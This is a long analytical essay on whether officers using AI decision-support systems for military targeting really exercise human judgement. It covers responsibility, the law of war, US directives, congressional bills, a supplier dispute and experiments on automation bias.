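*Difference* means that the outcome would have changed if the person had judged differently. Suppose an officer rejects a target, the software returns it to the queue, and a colleague later approves it. The officer had authority, but the rejection made no difference. The test works less well for groups. If three officers vote unanimously, no single vote changes the result, although together they decide it.

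Operators must have a real chance to refuse. They need enough time and information, and refusing must not be too burdensome. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) notes that air defence operators may have only seconds to authorise an attack. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks. The burden of refusing is easier to overlook. If accepting a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, an officer has a reason to accept it just to avoid the extra work.

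*Reasons* means that the person understands what evidence supports the target and why it is worth attacking. An officer doesn't need to know how the software calculates a score, just as a captain doesn't need to know how to build a radar. Holland Michel, who is stricter, imagines a series of strikes recommended by software in which no civilian is hurt. If nobody in the chain of command understands the system and they trust it only for its results, he argues, the good record can't prove that they met their legal duties. This seems too strict about facts, since a good record is a sound reason to trust an instrument. But he is right about whether a target is worth attacking, because a record of correct labels is no reason to think that destroying a particular depot is worth the deaths it may cause.

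*Criteria* are the rules and settings that determine what the software looks for and puts first. An American analysis program called SKYNET rated a well-known journalist as more likely to belong to al-Qaeda than many actual members, because of the journalist's location and phone use. War reporters visit the same places as fighters and talk to the same people. An analyst could have foreseen this mistake from the criteria but not from the score alone.

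Criteria also include what a commander wants to increase. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with success. People can also adjust a plan to meet the criteria. Holland Michel describes planners who change a strike until the software's estimate of civilian harm falls. They may be trying in good faith to protect people, but they can fail to consider whether to strike at all.

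The same person can pass some tests and fail others. The Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds checking each name from Lavender had the authority to reject it, and a rejection would presumably have prevented the strike. But if they checked only that the target was a man, they relied on the software to determine whether he was a militant.

### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to five arrangements that a headquarters could plausibly use.

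| Arrangement | Authority | Difference | Refusal | Reasons | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer reads only the top of a ranked list | Yes | Only for the targets read | Yes | For the strike, seldom for the ranking | Only if the officer knows and can change the weights |
| A commander approves a whole batch | Yes | Yes, if the commander can remove single targets | Costly if the choice is all or nothing | For a few targets | Partly, through earlier orders |
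| The system attacks unless someone vetoes | Veto only | Only if the person reacts in time | Sometimes a matter of seconds | Often very few | Others usually set them beforehand |
| A filter removes options unseen | Yes | Only among the options shown | Yes, but without knowing the alternatives | Only for the options shown | Only if the commander set the filter |
| An engineer set the threshold months ago | Officer only | Yes for the officer; for the engineer, in borderline cases | Officer only | Officer, if the evidence is visible | Engineer only |

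Holland Michel says that ranking targets, even by something as simple as location, has a "direct and essential bearing" on the decision to attack any of them. That is true when people stop partway down the list, but much less so when they reach the end. Suppose software ranks 40 targets and an officer reads the top five. If colleagues read the other 35 the next day, the ranking has affected only the order of attack, but if the ammunition runs out after five, it has determined which targets escape.

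According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to help deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is an average of one target every 173 seconds. Nobody has explained publicly how commanders approved the targets, but one person could not have examined each one closely.

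Approving a batch of targets is reasonable if someone able to object has examined the evidence for each one. It fails when people at each level assume that people at another level have done this. If a commander signs for 200 targets, each 99 percent likely to be correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The commander can reasonably trust any one entry but should expect about two to be wrong. If the commander can only approve or reject the whole list, holding back one doubtful target delays the other 199.

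When a system **attacks unless vetoed**, the second premise of the official argument is false, because silence isn't approval. A silent operator may agree, but may also be looking at another screen or have lost the connection. Suppose an operator is busy half the time and catches 90 percent of mistakes when watching. Of 100 wrong targets, the system attacks 55. If it had to wait for approval, and targets lapsed when nobody answered, it would attack five. It would also fail to attack at least half of the correct targets, which could be fatal if they were incoming missiles. A system that attacks unless vetoed counts as an autonomous weapon system, even if its screen looks just like that of a support tool.

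Suppose a commander receives three plans for destroying a depot. A fourth plan was to wait two days until the workers next door had left, but the software discarded it because it drops any plan that takes more than 24 hours. If the commander set that limit, the filter is carrying out the commander's decision. If a contractor set it to keep the list short, the contractor ruled out the safest plan without knowing that the depot existed. The screen looks the same in both cases, so watching the commander choose wouldn't show who ruled out the fourth plan.

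An engineer who sets a threshold at 0.60 is choosing, in general, how many false alarms to tolerate. Suppose an officer later sees a truck that scored 0.61, studies the image and finds a launch tube. The officer has still decided that the truck is a target. But if the officer treats the yellow box around the truck as proof, they have left that judgement to a setting the engineer chose for other places and other trucks.

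The thresholds that engineers set can change later. Israeli intelligence officers cited by Holland Michel said that a targeting algorithm was adjusted in the first weeks of the Gaza war so that it needed less evidence to mark a person as a member of an armed group. That adjustment could expose many people to attack at once, so it deserved at least as much scrutiny as any single strike.

A single system can find the target, identify it, rank it and plan the attack. Holland Michel argues that the person is then left with one choice, whether to trust the system, and he thinks this blurs the line between support and decision. An airline passenger makes a similar choice, and it is a real one, but the passenger doesn't decide the route.

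### Haven't staff officers always done this?

Commanders have never examined everything themselves. A staff officer who briefs three plans has discarded others, and an analyst who labels a building a "command post" has framed later discussions of it. If a commander doesn't really decide when someone else has filtered the options, then commanders didn't really decide in 1944 or 1991 either. On this view, a decision support system that filters options does nothing new.

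Several people who know these systems well would agree with much of this. Kahn traces a continuous line from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped aircrews calculate when to release their bombs, through guidance kits that need only coordinates, to automatic target recognition. She adds that militaries have never required direct human control of every system they delegate a task to. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) describes the belief that AI has removed humans from the loop as a persistent misunderstanding, and holds that human judgement remains central to targeting in Iran. Holland Michel, though much more worried, accepts that all intelligence analysis depends on assumptions.

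Human filtering can also be haphazard. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Those reports were dropped without anyone assessing their value. Software that processes every report may make the selection less haphazard.

Critics have four replies to the objection, and they aren't equally good.

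Scale is the weakest reason to treat decision support software differently from other influences on commanders, because written orders spread just as widely. A bad setting in Maven could mislead many headquarters, while a staff officer with a bad rule of thumb misleads one. But the order that loosened Israel's limits on civilian harm reached a whole army without software.

Opacity is a better reply, though it doesn't apply to all software. A formula for an aircraft's range is easier to inspect than a colonel's intuition, but a trained model is no easier, since it may contain millions of numerical settings that no person chose individually. Staff officers can also give false reasons for their advice, but a commander can ask them unexpected questions, and a good officer will volunteer doubts. Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the typical weaknesses of AI.

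Shared errors are a more serious difference. Suppose three analysts each misidentify 10 percent of objects, independently of one another. A majority of them will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If all three instead accept labels from the same model, which is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority will also be wrong 10 percent of the time. People also copy each other's mistakes, as the agencies that reviewed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did. Software can make such copying routine, especially when one program's output goes straight into the next. But developers can correct a shared error for everyone at once, provided that someone finds it.

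Answerability matters most after something goes wrong. A staff officer knows beforehand that an investigator can question them about their advice. The investigator can't question software, and the people who chose its settings may work for a company outside the chain of command. Holland Michel notes that the law in some countries may shield such companies from liability. Kahn expects militaries to write rules that assign responsibility for these accidents, as they do when ships run aground. Such rules are possible, so the gap isn't inherent in the technology. Until militaries write them, though, replacing a staff officer with software removes someone investigators could ask for an explanation.

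The objection therefore refutes the claim that software decides whenever it filters, but it doesn't show that the official argument is right. If staff officers have always done part of the deciding, then final approval was only part of the decision even before computers.

Bode argues that the ability to choose and act is distributed between people and machines. It arises from how they work together, and can lie nearer the human or the machine end of a spectrum. She therefore thinks the question is wrong if it treats them as separate parties with separate shares. She recommends that armed forces map where each use falls on the spectrum, and suggests that being nearer the machine end may be less troubling when processing data than when nominating targets. Her account describes a headquarters better than the official argument does, but it is less helpful to an investigator who has to work out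 which person should answer for a strike, a difficulty she acknowledges.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats in the debate on autonomous weapons demand *meaningful human control*, which means that people have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. One purpose of this control is to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

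The phrase "meaningful human control" was popular before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person may influence the wrong part of the process, lack information or misunderstand what the system can do. Their theory borrows from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose work on free will holds that people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it was their own and responds to reasons. Someone acting under a powerful drug may cause harm without meeting that standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person to a system of people, software and displays, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

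**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. For the facts, they adapt an account of knowledge by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose an officer uses a system to find out whether children are at a target. The system tracks that fact if both of these statements are true:

- If children were present, the system would report them.
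- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

The statements are about what *would* happen, so one correct answer doesn't show that a system meets them. For example, one program distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. At Minab, the database entry would have been the same whether the building held sailors or pupils.

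The system must also act on what people care about. If a commander would call off a strike because children are present, the commander has to learn of them in time, and the order to stop has to take effect. A system that detects the children but doesn't show them on the commander's screen fails to track the commander's reasons, even though it has tracked the facts.

**Tracing** requires that people can always follow the outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or using the system. The standard example is a drunk driver who can't control the car when it crashes, but who chose to drink earlier. Similarly, if a commander switches on a veto mode knowing that operators will have five seconds to react, responsibility for a wrong attack goes back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what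 they ought to do. If a design fault makes that impossible, responsibility may lie with the designers instead.

Under the theory, the reasons a system tracks can be those of designers, lawmakers or other people instead of the operator's. An automatic filter that reliably removes hospitals from target lists could therefore be under meaningful human control even with no one watching it. An officer who approves every target by hand might not have such control if the display would look the same whatever was in the building.

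Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone still has to decide how much reliability is enough and whose reasons count. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. The requirement of tracing to "at least one human" could also be too easy to satisfy, because an organisation can nearly always find someone to name.

### Who gets the blame?

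The person blamed for an accident is often the one who was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

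Another case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, is closer to the argument from approval. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A rule that humans always make the final decision can have the same effect. If the software only advises, every wrong strike is by definition a human's wrong decision, even when the person had no way of seeing the mistake.

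Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. Her examples are few and civilian, so they show how misplaced blame arises but not how common it is.

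Bode applies the idea to armed forces, and the military record supports it in part. The Patriot officer faced a possible reprimand, although his commanders had set up the arrangement that misled him. The Minab case fits less well, because blame shifted away from the analysts and towards trust in AI. Holland Michel warns that a harmful software error may come to seem blameless, like a faulty fuse in a missile.

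A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed. The approving officer would answer for the evidence on the screen, and the commander who allowed 20 seconds per target would answer for whatever nobody could check in that time. An officer who knows the time is too short and keeps approving targets would still be responsible, much like the driver who chose to drink. But the officer has a harder choice than the driver did, because refusing to approve targets may mean defying a superior in the middle of a war.

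## How do law and military rules draw the line?

The law of war places duties on more people than the officer who approves a strike. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds "those who plan or decide upon" an attack. On a natural reading, an analyst who nominates a depot and a specialist who picks the bomb are both planning an attack, so the duties apply to them too. American military policy, by contrast, regulates weapons that can select or engage targets and mostly leaves out software that advises people.

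### Checking a target under Article 57

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. It added that commanders have to decide using the information reasonably available to them, which means they don't have to be certain before attacking.

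Lawyers judge decisions to use force by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. The test concerns what commanders knew and could have found out, rather than how the attack turned out.

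Suppose software labels a building as a command post, and one click would show that the record is eight years old. A commander who doesn't click makes poor use of the available information. If the display hides the date, relying on the label is easier to defend, but a commander who knows that such records go out of date can still ask for a new image. Reliance is also easier to defend when testers have measured the software's error rate in similar conditions. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, describes a clear failure, in which a "human rubber stamp" launches an attack based solely on a system's output, without considering other reasonably available information.

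Software can also raise the standard planners are held to. If a program can search public maps for schools in seconds, that search has become feasible, and planners have less excuse for skipping it. The ICRC already recommends checking public sources for signs of civilians before attacks in cities, and thinks AI could help.

Time pressure is harder to judge when commanders create it. An air defence crew facing a missile can't wait for another satellite image. Staff with 1,000 targets to check in a day may not have time for one either, but only because of the plan they are carrying out. If a full schedule were always an excuse, a commander could weaken the duty to check each target by adding more targets. It makes more sense to treat the pace as a planning decision that the commander also has to justify. The need for surprise might justify a rushed check of an air defence radar on the first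 night of a war, but it is a weaker reason to rush the check of a warehouse.

The Minab strike shows how demanding the duty to verify a target can be, when the target is fixed. Just Security argues that feasible verification requires at least reasonably current data. The US data on the building was years out of date, though unclassified satellite images showed the change.

### Honest mistakes and non-parties

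None of the main parties to the Iran war has ratified Additional Protocol I. The United States and Iran signed it, but Israel never did. India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined it either. Customary law, meaning rules that states follow in practice and accept as obligatory, still binds these states. According to Just Security, it includes the duty to verify targets. Under its law of war manual, the Pentagon presumes that schools are civilian.

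States disagree more about the legal consequences of relying in good faith on wrong data. Just Security treats the duty to distinguish civilian from military objects as objective, so an attack on a school breaches it whatever the attackers believed. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. The two views may often lead to the same result in practice, because staff who skipped feasible checks will struggle to show that their belief was reasonable. Skipping those checks is also a separate breach.

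To prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor generally has to show intent and knowledge as well as a breach, and even gross negligence is not enough. The United States is not a party to that treaty. Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a better fit for a case like Minab because negligence can be enough to convict. But it covers only uniformed personnel, so it wouldn't reach a contractor who carelessly set a threshold. Prosecutors must also show that a particular person neglected a particular duty, so the offence fits poorly when a dozen people each overlook the same record over ten years.

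### Does the software need a legal review?

Article 57 probably doesn't apply to an engineer who set a threshold months earlier with no attack in mind. Article 36 of the protocol applies at that earlier stage. It requires a state that develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision support system (DSS) counts as any of these.

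On a narrow reading, a decision support system that displays a map with yellow boxes is not a means of warfare, because the map does not itself injure anyone. Armies don't submit binoculars or weather forecasts for legal review, though both help people aim. If everything that informs an attack counted as a means of warfare, the term would be too broad to be useful.

The broader reading rests on the word "method". In the ICRC's view, methods include systems that influence how a force uses its weapons, and a program that ranks targets does that. The ICRC says states *must* review an AI-DSS that forms part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which they expect to use such a system. For other AI-DSS involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it says only that states *should consider* a review, at least as good practice. This division is sensible because a target list is meant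 to direct weapons, while a weather forecast can serve many purposes.

Few decision support systems are unlawful in themselves, unlike poison gas, which lawyers can reject outright because every use of it is illegal. A legal review would therefore have to consider how people would use the system. Whether Maven Smart System helps its users comply with the law depends on the data, how much time they have and how much they trust it. The ICRC therefore wants reviewers to consider automation bias, and to repeat the review whenever a change to the system alters its function or effects. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy would make that difficult. It aims to adopt new AI models within 30 days of release, so each model could require another review before lawyers had learned much about the last one.

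### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain weapons before the department develops or fields them. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate" has never had a clear definition.

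The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the lack of attention to these tools to a mistaken belief that software preserves human judgment as long as it doesn't carry out the attack.

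Because of this boundary, the directive can cover one program but not another that does the same thing. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the directive if it points out possible targets to its operator and the operator selects one. If the same program instead runs in a headquarters and shows the same list to an officer, who sends the coordinates to an artillery battery, it isn't part of a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply.

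The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, but no new version seems to be public. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, calls for "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system whose target lists need an officer's approval already does that, so the phrase gives little reason to expect new rules for decision support. The memorandum also replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

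Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already set that direction in January. His memoranda called for the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed", according to the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). An instruction of 9 January required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which makes the law the limit instead of what a supplier or a cautious official will allow. For decision support, that law consists mostly of the general duties in Article 57, and no American statute specifies how closely an officer must examine a target nomination.

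Allies' rules have some of the same gaps. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement", but only in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 principles cover all military AI and include accountability and traceability, but they are too general to determine how long anyone should spend checking a target. The Israeli military described a more direct rule in 2024, saying that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. If officers' accounts of 20-second checks of names from Lavender are accurate, staff were not following that rule or had come to treat so brief a check as verification.

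### A line drawn by a supplier

Companies can also set limits by contract. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

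Both bans conflicted with the demand for any lawful use. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the new term by the 27th, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, three days after the war with Iran began, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a significant supply chain risk. Officials then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Just after that period ended, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to finishing moving its classified work off them.

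The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed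 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Neither ban covered decision support. Planners had reportedly used Claude within Maven to help generate target lists, which a ban on autonomous warfare permits as long as a person decides on each attack. The company's limit was roughly the same as the one in Directive 3000.09. Even a complete victory in court would not determine how much time an officer spends reviewing each nominated target.

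There are reasonable arguments for and against letting suppliers set limits. Suppliers may know better than their customers where a model fails, and a contract can take effect while legislators are still debating. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and commanders can't easily plan around a tool whose maker might forbid a use during a war.

A supplier's limits last only while the customer needs that supplier. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI after its break with Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A Pentagon official also stated under oath that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to Maven's work on strikes in Iran. Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum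 Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. If agencies carry this out, suppliers will have little power to set limits, and the matter will be left to Congress and the Pentagon.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security compared them and found that nearly all require some form of human control, but none fully defines it. Their most relevant provisions for people who use decision support differ considerably:

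| Sponsors | Provision |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need to reduce risks to life |
| Schiff | Operators assess outputs against US and international law; tests include realistic civilian presence |
| Slotkin | Show that systems used for force make no more errors than trained operators |
| Gillibrand | Send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for further review |
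| Kelly | Design and test systems to strengthen human understanding; train people to work with them |
| Kelly and Cotton | Study how AI affects the skills and performance of personnel |

Slotkin's standard is the easiest to measure. Based on the figures Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven would not have met it when identifying tanks. But even software that met the standard could make the overall result worse if analysts stopped looking for its mistakes.

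The two chambers have since written their own versions into drafts of the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would bring decision support under Directive 3000.09. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to write guidelines for AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The guidelines would cover planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change". But the draft leaves most of the guidelines' content to the Pentagon, which could meet the requirement with weak ones.

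The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. It would require systems to let people supervise them and step in, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The target selection records would be especially useful for decision support, because an investigator could see what the software had proposed and why. Other requirements, such as a means of terminating an engagement, make sense for a weapon but not for a program that only recommends a target. The draft would also put the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change it by rewriting the directive.

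Both the Senate draft and Slotkin's bill keep the word "appropriate" to describe the required level of human judgment. One critic told Responsible Statecraft that leaving it undefined in Slotkin's bill was a "loophole". Some vagueness is hard to avoid, since shooting down an incoming missile and striking a warehouse call for different amounts of thought. But a court or inspector would struggle to say when an officer had fallen short. Enforcement may also be weak because the Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, and the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

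Congress could instead set a minimum time for human decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. This would be easy to enforce and would stop the fastest approvals. It would be far too low a standard for target lists, because the officers in Gaza reportedly took 20 seconds and still checked little more than whether the target was a man.

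The drafts predate a hearing on 16 September at which, Oliverio reported, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a House body that cannot pass bills, so its hearing could influence the defence bill only indirectly. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

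### Talks between states

United Nations General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted on 24 December 2024, covers military AI as a whole, including decision support. It affirms that international law applies to the technology and asks the secretary-general to collect views on its opportunities and risks, but it does not set limits on any system.

In its reply, the ICRC proposed keeping AI-DSS out of nuclear command and control and barring their recommendations from feeding directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Under the second rule, software could give an officer a list of suspected fighters but could not send the list straight to drones that would attack them without further human action. The rule would keep a person between the list and the weapon, although that person might do very little. Human Rights Watch's June briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military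 Domain* (2026), draws on the group's research into Israel's automated tools in Gaza and its longer campaign on autonomous weapons.

More than 50 states have joined the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration treats decision support as a military use of AI and asks states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. It addresses the problem more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, but it isn't legally binding, and China and Russia have not joined.

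Binding rules are more likely to come from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but those rules would probably leave out most decision support. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on weapons reviews, urged states to use the convention's 2026 review conference to move towards negotiating a treaty. It also asked them to give specific attention to AI-led targeting systems, because a treaty on weapons that attack by themselves need not cover a target list that a person approves.

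When US President Biden and Chinese President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account. On other military uses of AI, the account mentions only the need to develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible" manner. That wording sets no requirement for how people should review a list of targets for conventional strikes.

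## Which safeguards keep human judgement in the decision?

Most of these rules require human judgement without saying how a headquarters should protect it. Armed forces can change what the software shows and when, or how they staff and check the work around it. The best experiments on these safeguards used students and other civilians, often on tasks unlike those in war, so they are more useful for choosing which safeguards to test than for predicting how well each would work in a targeting cell.

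### Does adding a person help?

A person and a machine working together don't reliably do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In one study the paper cites, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

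Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in a larger analysis of newer systems. They used AI agents to extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, the human-AI pair performed about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the difference.

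Human-AI pairs can perform well overall but poorly when the AI is wrong, which is when human judgement matters most. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which pairs did better than either people or AI alone on three reading and reasoning tasks. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, the pairs did worse than people working without it.

If software becomes better than analysts at recognising launchers, having an analyst confirm every label could add errors. Analysts contribute more when they have information the software lacks, such as that aid convoys use the road. However accurate the software is, someone still has to weigh the expected deaths against the military gain.

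### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One way to prevent anchoring is to make analysts record their own judgement before they see the software's label. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave an assessment too, which was wrong in one case out of three. On that case, 66 percent of those who judged first were accurate, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the AI's answer first.

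Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first were shown the wrong answer and could confirm or change their judgement. Their accuracy fell to 43 percent, not significantly better than the other group's 34 percent at the same step. So a first judgement may do little good if the same person can immediately drop it. A headquarters could instead send every disagreement between analyst and software to a second analyst.

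*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs that force people to reflect. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

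| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced reflection more than tripled participants' success rate on questions the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three forced-reflection designs didn't differ significantly from one another. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so user satisfaction is a poor basis for choosing a design.

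In targeting, the main drawback of these safeguards is the time they take. A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 targets adds more than eight hours of staff time, and an officer may spend the wait looking at another screen. Officers also can't judge every image before seeing the software's output when the software is meant to search more images than people can look at. Judging first is better suited to the last check before a strike, or to a random sample of detections.

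### Explanations, uncertainty and dates

An AI's explanations should help people notice faulty reasoning, but they can also increase misplaced trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without examining the explanation's content.

The closest test to a military task is in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In it, 131 Australian students chose which of two drones to send on each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. The software recommended the right drone 75 percent of the time. In half of the missions, a fuller display, designed in consultation with Australia's defence organisation, showed how the software had scored each drone. With this display, students decided faster and accepted correct advice more often (91 percent of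 the time, up from 86). But they rejected wrong advice about as often as they did without it (73 percent of the time, compared with 72), even though the mistake was visible on the screen as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

Half of the students also saw the advice labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Advice with the first label was right 90 percent of the time, and advice with the second was right 60 percent of the time. The labels brought no overall improvement. Students who saw "somewhat confident" rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice.

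These results are a reason to use confidence scores differently, not hide them. If testers have confirmed that the scores are reliable, a commander can order a new image of every target below a set score, so that each officer doesn't have to decide what "somewhat confident" means.

The date of a piece of intelligence is easier to act on. The ICRC wants interfaces to show users how current the underlying data is and how much weight the system gives it. An officer who sees that the last image is seven years old knows to ask for a newer one. But the date has to be when someone last verified the fact, because editing a file can change its date. And if most records are old, users will soon ignore warnings that appear on nearly every line.

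### Showing what the software rejected

Commanders can't question an option they never see. In another drone experiment, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the software showed its recommended plan beside an alternative and compared the two. Such a comparison is practical for two plans, but not for the 300 that software can generate for one problem.

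Software could instead group the rejected plans by the rule that removed them. If a commander saw that 41 plans were removed because they would have taken more than 24 hours, they would know that waiting was possible and could relax the limit. This seems worth testing, but the drone experiments don't show whether it would work, because every student saw both plans. It would also take time, particularly if commanders reopened every filter.

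### Blocking approval until someone has checked

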